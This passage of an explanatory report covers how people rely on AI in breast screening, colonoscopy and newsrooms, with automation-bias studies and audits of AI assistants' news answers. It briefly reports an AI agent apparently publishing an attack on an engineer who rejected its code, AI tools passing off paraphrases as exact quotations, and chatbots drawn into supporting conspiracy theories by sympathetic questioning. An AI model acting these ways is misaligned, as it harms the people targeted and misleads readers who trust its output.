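The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with AI and compared which cancers each pair would have flagged. The human-plus-AI pair flagged 231 cancers that two humans missed, and two humans flagged 40 that the human-plus-AI pair missed. Of these, 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40 were of the more dangerous kinds.

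Before arbitration, the gain of 231 cancers was much larger than the loss of 40, which suggests that the AI's errors differed substantially from the first reader's. However, if panels at all five services had treated the AI's findings as the London readers did, most of the 231 would have been dismissed again. A programme that tracked only the total number of cancers it found would record an improvement, even though some women whom the old arrangement would have flagged were now going home with a clear result.

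### The same model in every clinic

Human readers have weaknesses too, but these differ from one clinic to the next. If all clinics used the same model, they would share its weaknesses. Denmark's capital region has come close to this arrangement. Since November 2021 it has used one commercial AI system to decide which mammograms need two readers, and about 70% now have only one, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the change, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures come from different years, so other changes may have contributed.

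A shared model could fail on one make of scanner. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's AI, but they make up 16% of the machines in the British programme. On Siemens images, Warren and colleagues found that sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. That gap amounts to two women, since only 35 in the group had cancer. Kelly and colleagues had far more Siemens images, including those of an entire service, and found that performance was essentially consistent across manufacturers.

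The AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model, against 6.3% on the older one, even though Hologic machines had supplied 88.7% of the training images. A manufacturer's share of the training data was therefore a poor guide to where problems would arise. Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which a scanner company's software upgrade changed an AI's performance. Such an upgrade could affect many clinics in the same week, which would make it a common-cause failure.

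A programme-wide average can hide such a failure. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 800 have a cancer that a good reader could find. The human reader catches 75% of these cancers and the AI catches 90%, and their errors are unrelated, so both miss about 20. Then suppose the AI stops detecting cancers on one make of scanner, which serves 16% of the women. Of the 128 women in that group with such a cancer, the number missed by both rises from about 3 to 32. But the share of cancers caught by at least one of them across the whole programme falls only from 97.5% to about 94%.

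The human reader still protects most of the women in this example because they read every image without the AI's help. The loss could be greater where the AI also decides which women get a second human reader, since a falsely low score would remove the second reader and reassure the first. Repeated screening normally gives a woman another chance if one round misses her cancer, but the same model on the same scanner could miss it again.

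### Monitoring after installation

An AI that recalls too many women is easy to notice. Kelly and colleagues ran an AI at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had used images from about eight years earlier to set its threshold for recommending a recall. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

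Comparison with the human readers revealed this problem. Their recall rates also changed over the period, so a fixed target would have been less informative. A programme that dropped human first readings would lose this check.

An AI that recalls too few women is harder to detect, because a missed cancer initially looks the same as a healthy breast. The London deployment covered 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in only 73 of them. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing performance within a subgroup, such as one ethnic group or one scanner type, requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But at the rate of about 8 per 1,000 in their own study, 150 cancers would require nearly 19,000 examinations. A service that screens 30,000 women a year would need more than six years to carry out that many examinations in a group that makes up a tenth of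 its population.

Combining data from many clinics would reveal a fault sooner, and it is simplest when all the clinics use the same model. If the clinics were split equally among five models, evidence about each model would accumulate a fifth as fast. Using several models limits how many women one fault can harm, but it also delays the discovery of that fault.

Screening records need to be more complete and consistent. At both London centres, the local database contained fewer interval cancers than the national system, and the researchers had to add cases to make up the difference. A clinic that judged its AI by local records alone would therefore undercount missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues also found ethnicity data incomplete or inconsistent. Their mixed-ethnicity group included only 21 women with cancer, too few to establish whether the AI worked as well for them as for other women.

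Installing AI could also remove a check that paperwork provides. Eight of the nine British services that the researchers interviewed still used paper to move cases along, and staff regarded it as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result. Kelly and colleagues recommend fully digital records because AI can't use paper. Digital records would make the AI easier to monitor, but services would need another way to catch a result attached to the wrong woman.

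A larger British trial, EDITH, will test five AI systems at about 30 sites, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The trial was recruiting in November 2025, and the researchers plan to include 660,000 women, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). A human expert will read every image, and human arbitration will settle the final decisions, according to the University of Warwick's website for the trial. The researchers will follow the women for four years after their screening episode closes, so the first results on recalls should arrive long before the full count of missed cancers.

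## Doctors who see the AI's answer first

The Swedish screening trial did not measure how much the AI's score and marks influenced the radiologists' judgments. Smaller experiments can measure this, because the researchers control what the doctor sees and know when the AI's answer is wrong.

### Two names on the report

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, for unrelated reasons. If the radiologist reads without seeing the AI's answer, both are wrong in 1% of cases. Now suppose the radiologist sees the answer first, adopts it in half of the cases and reads independently in the other half. The radiologist is still wrong 10% of the time, because errors copied from the AI replace errors the radiologist would have made alone. But the chance that both are wrong is now:

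0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.5%

The earlier formula gives the same figure for an error correlation of 0.5. When the two error rates are equal, the correlation is the share of cases in which the radiologist adopts the AI's answer. The radiologist now catches 45% of the AI's errors, down from 90%.

The report still contains two opinions, and the radiologist's accuracy has not changed, but disagreements fall from 18% of cases to 9%. The calculation probably understates the loss of independent checking, because it assumes that the radiologist copies the AI's answer at random. Doctors have the most reason to defer when they are unsure, which is when a separate opinion is most useful.

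### Wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of this effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists were told was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

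Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that the 12 mammograms were no harder than the others and that a radiologist either copied the suggestion or ignored it. Under those assumptions, the gap between the two measured figures equals the share of cases in which the radiologist copied the suggestion.

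| Experience | Readers | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Estimated share copied | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. In the release, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to sway beginners, but their effect on experts surprised him.

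The experiment did not include readings without a suggestion, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better alone. The estimates suggest that many would not have. The inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, compared with an estimated 49% on their own. If that estimate is roughly correct, copying suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time made these readers more accurate but removed most of their value as a check on the suggestions.

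The suggestions were simulated, and they were wrong far more often than a product in routine screening should be. The AI tested in five British services wrongly flagged about 6% of the women without cancer. A lower error rate would mislead doctors less often but would not make any one wrong suggestion easier to resist. As in the flight simulations, frequent errors gave participants more reason to be suspicious than they would have in routine work.

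### The same readers with a real product

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a commercial AI system and did include unaided readings. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the study, first read the mammograms of 758 women without the AI. Half of the women had cancer. Two radiologists read each case, and any case that either flagged was settled by discussion. Six weeks later they repeated the procedure with the AI's scores and marks on the screen.

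| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

On both measures, the radiologists moved towards the AI. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. After seeing its output, they withdrew a suspicion 168 times and raised a new one only six times. They gave up 17% to 29% of findings involving asymmetry or distorted tissue, which are subtle signs, but only 8% of those involving calcium deposits, which are easier to see.

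The procedure still looked like double reading, because the second reader did not know the first reader's answer. But both readers had seen the same AI output, and so had the people who settled the cases. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, people at each step therefore had to detect it despite having seen that score.

The change also had benefits. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women, and about two-thirds of the suspicions they withdrew were about women who didn't have cancer. That share would be much larger in ordinary screening, where more than 99% of women are healthy. Without the AI, these radiologists had also flagged far more women than screening radiologists normally do, probably because they had noticed how many of the women had cancer. The AI brought their rate closer to normal. They always read the images without the AI first, so familiarity with the images may also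 have contributed to the change.

Whether a doctor reads a scan before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter a good deal. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainee radiologists rate 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later the trainees saw their own ratings again, together with the output of a real AI product, and changed only 9.7% of them. That figure is not directly comparable with the estimates from Dratsch's experiment, because a doctor has no reason to change a rating when the AI agrees with it. But recording a judgment first at least preserves the doctor's original answer, which is why it is commonly proposed as a way to keep readings independent.

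### Second readers who doubted the AI

A result in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Dratsch's. Four radiologists at French hospitals read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. On each image they saw the boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. The first reader was a commercial AI in about half of the cases and another radiologist in the rest. The boxes looked alike, and the researchers identified the first reader as AI or human in only half of the cases.

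The odds that the second readers would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They also made more corrections when the researchers revealed the first reader's identity, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6%.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, whereas Sossavi and colleagues compared an AI's opinion with a person's. A doctor can be strongly influenced by any earlier opinion and still be less influenced by an AI's than by a colleague's. The French data fit this description, since the odds of a correct final decision were about 51 times higher when the first reading was correct. Much of that gap must come from easy cases that everybody gets right, but the influence of the first reading could still be large.

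The readers had also learned different things about the AI beforehand. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten cases in which every AI suggestion was right, while Sossavi's received a page describing the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. The AI's mistakes were probably also easier to recognise in Sossavi's study. The AI put boxes on more than a quarter of the healthy breasts, and two experts later found only normal tissue in some of the boxes. A box directs the reader to a particular spot, where a harmless calcium deposit may be easy to see, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating gives the reader nothing specific to examine, and the neighbouring ratings may seem almost as reasonable.

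This may also explain which errors the French readers caught. The first readers, human and AI together, raised 394 false alarms and missed 52 cancers, counting every breast in every reading. The second readers corrected 193 of the false alarms (49%) but only 20 of the missed cancers (38%). Their greater scepticism towards the AI mainly concerned its false alarms. When the first reader missed a cancer, the second reader had no box to question. Training similarly reduced how often Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, but not how often they failed to notice what the aid had missed.

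Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss real cancers. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked correctly, while no second reader dismissed one that a colleague had marked. The London arbitration panels had treated the AI's findings similarly. Overall, 80.8% of final decisions were correct when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. Second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected a colleague, but the AI had also raised many more false alarms.

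Whether doctors trust an AI too much or too little therefore depends partly on what they have been told about it and how it presents its answer. In either case their readings aren't independent of the AI, because even a doctor who routinely discounts its marks is reacting to them.

### Trainees and written risk estimates

Chatbots can give a doctor an opinion in words and numbers rather than marks on an image. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of such opinions on 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional breast cases as text reports, each with an estimated risk of cancer, and two radiologists checked them. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate, typically off by about 40 percentage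 points. Each trainee saw only one version of each case.

The ten junior trainees recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. In the cases that described a cancer, they were right 23 times out of 25 with a sensible estimate and 12 times out of 25 with a wrong one. The ten senior trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, did almost as well with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a sensible one (90.7%).

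Some trainees rated the findings correctly but still followed the AI's wrong estimate when recommending what to do for the patient. Among cases where the estimate was wrong and the trainee's rating was correct, 19.4% ended with a recommendation that matched the estimate. A hospital that compared only the ratings would have missed this.

The senior trainees resisted the AI's wrong answers better than Dratsch's experts, who had many more years of practice. This may be because the trainees' cases described the findings in words, so a trainee who knew the rules could see that the AI's estimate did not fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the evidence first, and the AI's answer can affect that search. The trainee study was small, and participants filled in an anonymous online form without supervision, so some may have looked things up.

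Experience gave similar protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a bulging blood vessel, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Together, the experiments suggest that experience reduces the influence of a wrong answer, though how much varies widely with the task.

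### Detection on days without AI

Hiding the AI's answer from doctors can restore their independence only if they can still do the work without the AI. The main evidence that they might lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

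Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

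The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. This was about 3 percentage points higher than on days without it, but about 3 points lower than before AI was introduced, although chance could explain the second difference. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would conclude that AI had improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of AI may have the same problem. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the group without AI no longer represents ordinary care, and the trial exaggerates the benefit.

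### Objections to the Polish study

The study was observational and did not assign centres to adopt AI or go without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. Tired or hurried doctors would also help to explain why the detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it.

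Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination did not change.

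Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study that supports this, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less actively when the AI is off. The effect on the patient examined that day is much the same whether the cause is a lost skill or a new habit, but a habit should be easier to reverse.

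In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. That condition is hard to meet, because there is usually no sign that the AI is misleading. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Sánchez also concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

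### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

The closest thing to a replication so far did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

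| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their final rate was almost the same as their first once the researchers accounted for which doctors had performed the examinations, although the raw figure was higher. The trial therefore found no sign that they had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the software.

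The two studies may both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for months, but less so for one that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice the AI's mistakes, because those doctors are in the same situation as the Polish ones.

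There are other possible explanations. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it and would then have had no reason to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to overlook. The trial does not rule out a modest loss either, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the Polish drop.

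Neither study included doctors who had learned with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees who look for the AI's marks may never develop the search patterns of a skilled doctor. Testing this would require a comparison group that trains without AI, which will be harder to assemble as more hospitals leave the AI on.

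## Newsrooms and audiences that rely on AI for facts

A false sentence in a news report may never be discovered, unlike most missed cancers, so newsrooms try to catch errors before they publish. Reporters use AI assistants to find and summarise material, and some readers now ask them for the news instead of going to a newspaper or broadcaster.

### How a newsroom checks a claim

Suppose a source tells a local reporter that the council will close the town's swimming pool. The reporter can ask a second person with first-hand knowledge of the plan, such as a councillor who attended the meeting. The reporter can also ask for the original document, the council's budget. An editor then reads the story and may ask how the reporter knows. If a mistake still gets into print, somebody who knows better may complain, and the newspaper publishes a correction.

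These checks catch different errors. A second source can expose a first source who is lying or has misremembered. The document can expose a reporter who has misunderstood the plan or misquoted it. Editors usually see the story but not the evidence behind it, so they are less likely to catch a false claim if it sounds plausible. Some magazines employ fact-checkers who check every statement against the evidence, but few daily newsrooms can afford that.

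A second source provides no independent check on a claim it got from the first, just as a clock radio can't show that an oven clock is slow when both keep time from the same power grid. If a press release contains a wrong figure and 20 websites repeat it, a reporter who finds the figure on all 20 still has only one source.

Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that Vice, Forbes and other outlets quoted an AI-generated art therapist. Each quotation could make the next one more likely, because a reporter who searched for the therapist's name would find well-known publications that seemed to have already checked the therapist's identity.

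### Agencies and press releases

Newsrooms relied on shared sources long before they had AI. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, examined 2,207 articles that five British national newspapers published over two weeks in 2006. They concluded that 60% of the articles came wholly or mainly from press releases or news agencies, which sell the same reports to many outlets. Only 12% clearly contained no such material.

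Much of this sharing makes sense. One agency reporter in a courtroom can serve a hundred newspapers, and the agency has its own editors and sends corrections to its customers. Press releases are riskier because they come from someone with an interest in the story. In both cases, a reader who compares two newspapers may be comparing two copies of one text.

AI makes it harder to see when news stories share a source. Newspapers often print agency copy almost word for word, so a careful reader can recognise it. An AI assistant can rewrite one press release in 20 different ways, and the results may look like 20 separate reports.

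AI also makes it easier to supply newsrooms with false material. Some online platforms pass reporters' requests for expert comment to public relations firms. Waugh's *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (2026) describes one such platform's efforts to keep out AI-written responses and identifies another three widely published experts who appear not to exist.

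Reporters who produce more stories have less time to check each one. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter at the business site was using AI to write more than 50 stories a day, most of the site's output. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story. Stories written that quickly may be accurate if they summarise reliable reports, but the reporter could hardly have had time to phone anyone to check those reports.

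### Quotations that nobody said

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had then apparently published an attack on him. The article attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never said or written.

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* gives theرeporter Benj Edwards's account of how this happened. He was in bed with a fever and wanted to extract exact quotations from a post on Shambaugh's blog. He tried an experimental AI tool, which would not process the post because it mentioned harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for exact quotations. This error was harder to notice than the first tool's failure because the paraphrase looked like what he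 wanted.

Checking the quotations against the blog post would have caught the error. Edwards had already copied the post's text, and searching it for each quotation would have taken a minute or two. He acknowledged that he had not done so. Edwards said the article's second author, Kyle Orland, had played no part in the error.

Ars Technica also had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it is "clearly labeled and presented for demonstration purposes", according to its *Editor's Note* (2026). The rule could not stop a reporter who did not realise he was breaking it. Orland told readers that he always followed it "to the best of my knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. He could not promise more, because nothing on the page showed where the quotations had come from.

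Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh noticed the error. He knew what he had said, which gave him an independent check that the editors lacked. The site withdrew the article within two days and later dismissed Edwards. Its editor said a review of recent work had found no other problems.

The *New York Times* made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The quotation appeared on page A7 of the print edition and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the newspaper's explanation that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper said the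 reporter "should have checked the accuracy" of the result.

The reporter did not check the quotation against the speech that the article cited. An editor would have had little reason to question it, because an opposition leader might well call defectors turncoats. A summary of somebody's real views, presented as a quotation, is especially hard to catch by reading alone. A reader appears to have spotted the problem and questioned the quotation in a reply to the reporter on social media the day after publication. The correction came 16 days after that. A check that depends on readers therefore also needs somebody at the newspaper to act on what they find.

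### Writers who did not exist

Other newsrooms have published work by invented writers. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, admitted in 2026 that it had run an AI-written column by a fake author. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, reports that the writer did not seem suspicious until an invoice arrived in a different name. In 2025, Wired magazine had discovered in the same way that a supposed freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", was not who they claimed to be.

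The editors in these cases read the articles before publication but had apparently not established who wrote them. Everything they knew about the writer could have come from the writer's own emails. An invoice provides a separate check because a payment has to reach a real account. This check worked even though it was meant to ensure that people were paid correctly, not to verify journalism. It happened after the Mississippi Free Press had published the column.

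These cases show how errors get past editors, but not how often, because Tobitt's list can include only the failures that somebody discovered. An invented quotation is most likely to be discovered if the person quoted is alive, reads the article and complains. If an AI tool invents a quotation from a dead scientist or a shopkeeper in another country, the error may stay in print. Tobitt also notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake writers before publication, and most of those successes probably never become public.

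### How many people get news from AI

Most people still don't ask AI assistants directly for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an annual international survey, reports that 10% of respondents had asked one for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of all respondents called AI assistants their main source of news.

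A separate survey later in the year produced a similar result, with 9% of people in six countries using AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024 (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). In Britain, a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom put the figure at one in five (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). But Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* cites Reuters Institute data showing no rise in weekly use in Britain or the United States. The surveys probably asked different questions, so the Ofcom figure is weak evidence of a sudden increase.

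Many more people see AI-written answers without looking for them. In the survey Simon describes, 57% had seen an AI answer or summary on a search page in the past week. Google restricts these summaries for breaking news, as the Reuters Institute points out, but shows them for many questions about a story's background.

For now, most people who use AI for news also have other sources to compare it with. The most intensive news readers are more than twice as likely to use it as people who look at the news once a day (18% against 7%). They are probably also among the most likely to notice when an AI answer conflicts with something they have read. If using AI for news spreads to people who follow the news less closely, the same error rate could mislead a larger share of users.

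Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. But only 21% of AI users said they chose it because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% said it was faster and easier. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that people may stop checking altogether if assistants become accurate enough.

### Whether people open the sources

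Many assistants list the pages on which they based an answer, so a reader can check them. It is unclear how many people do, partly because PPC Land's *News sites are dying* wrongly reports that only 4% of chatbot users always or often click through to the sources. The 4% is a share of all respondents to the Reuters Institute's survey, including those who never use AI for news. Only 9% of these respondents used AI for news, so the share among users is about 44%, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding.

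The survey relied on self-reports, and people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users in other research said they clicked through to links. That figure covers ChatGPT users in general, so it does not contradict the higher estimate for people who use AI for news.

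People who open sources from an AI answer are more likely than those who click from a search engine to say they want to verify the news or find out about the source, which is somewhat encouraging. They are less likely to click for more detail (51%, compared with 59% from a search engine).

Opening the source shows whether the assistant reported it correctly, but not whether the source itself is right. The largest audit of assistants' news answers, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, found both kinds of error. The table gives five examples from *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

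| Assistant's answer in 2025 | What the source contained | Would opening it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis is the current pope | The news that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him | Yes |
| US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" | Tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking | Yes |
| The EU has "Enlargement Goals for 2040" | Nothing, because the linked page did not exist | Yes |
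| NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | A 2023 article that was out of date | No, unless the reader noticed the date |
| Vladimir Putin has been president for 25 years | A summary stating that he had ruled for 25 years | Probably not; he was prime minister for four of them |

In the NATO example, the assistant cited its source accurately. A reader who opened the article would have seen that it matched the answer, and might have felt more confident in a false statement. Catching the error required a second, more recent source.

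### The 2025 audit as a baseline

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries carried out the EBU and BBC audit. In June and July 2025, they evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked all four assistants the same 30 questions, and some added questions about their own country.

The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information, with some answers counted in both categories.

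An answer that was entirely true could therefore count toward the 45% if it attributed a key claim to the wrong page. The 20% is the more relevant figure for somebody who only wants to know a fact, but a bad source matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check it, because looking at the source is the easiest way to find an error.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. EBU (2025) describes the problem as systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". All four assistants did have problems, but the choice of assistant clearly made a large difference.

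The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They compete with assistants for the public's attention, and the EBU and BBC call in their report for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The toolkit describes individual errors in enough detail for outsiders to judge them, which partly eases this concern.

AI companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants with stronger ones, so the 45% figure may no longer apply. But the EBU was still drawing attention to the study at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 2025 figures. A single audit from that summer can't show whether the assistants are improving. The EBU had said that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis.

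### Audits in 2026

A test in August 2026 had more favourable results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently promoted. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

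In an NPR test of how well AI chatbots and search engines spot foreign propaganda, the chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), and the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). Abu-Fadel (2026) reports these figures in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, an article that an AI drafted and a person edited. The chatbots actively debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, which leaves roughly 33 answers that neither debunked it nor counted as failures.

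The comparison, if anything, favored search engines. A results page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with one correct link among several false ones passed, even though a reader would still have had to choose the correct one. But a page of links shows the reader that sources disagree, while a chatbot settles the disagreement before the reader sees it.

AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links below them, although Google's summaries answered most questions correctly. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures still contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair, because questions built on propaganda test how an assistant handles misleading questions, and the results are weak evidence of how it would answer an ordinary one about tax or football.

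Other checks in 2026 found problems that the NPR test did not measure. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it published articles about those claims. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots used a source the EU has sanctioned. Abu-Fadel also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the pages cited beside them.

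Chatbots' answers also depend on how people phrase their questions. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes three studies in which chatbots often got facts right but failed on context and judgement. Gradual or sympathetic questioning could lead them to support conspiracy theories. Asking each question once, in neutral language, would not reveal this weakness.

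These audits differ too much in their questions and definitions to form a trend. The 45% figure covers any significant flaw in answers to general news questions, while the 6.7% figure covers only failures to challenge propaganda.

### Errors by people on the same questions

Defenders of AI assistants can fairly object that an error rate means little without a comparison to journalists, who also make mistakes. In *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) asked thousands of people cited in stories in 14 American newspapers to review those stories, and they reported errors in 61% of the stories. He later found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed stories he examined.

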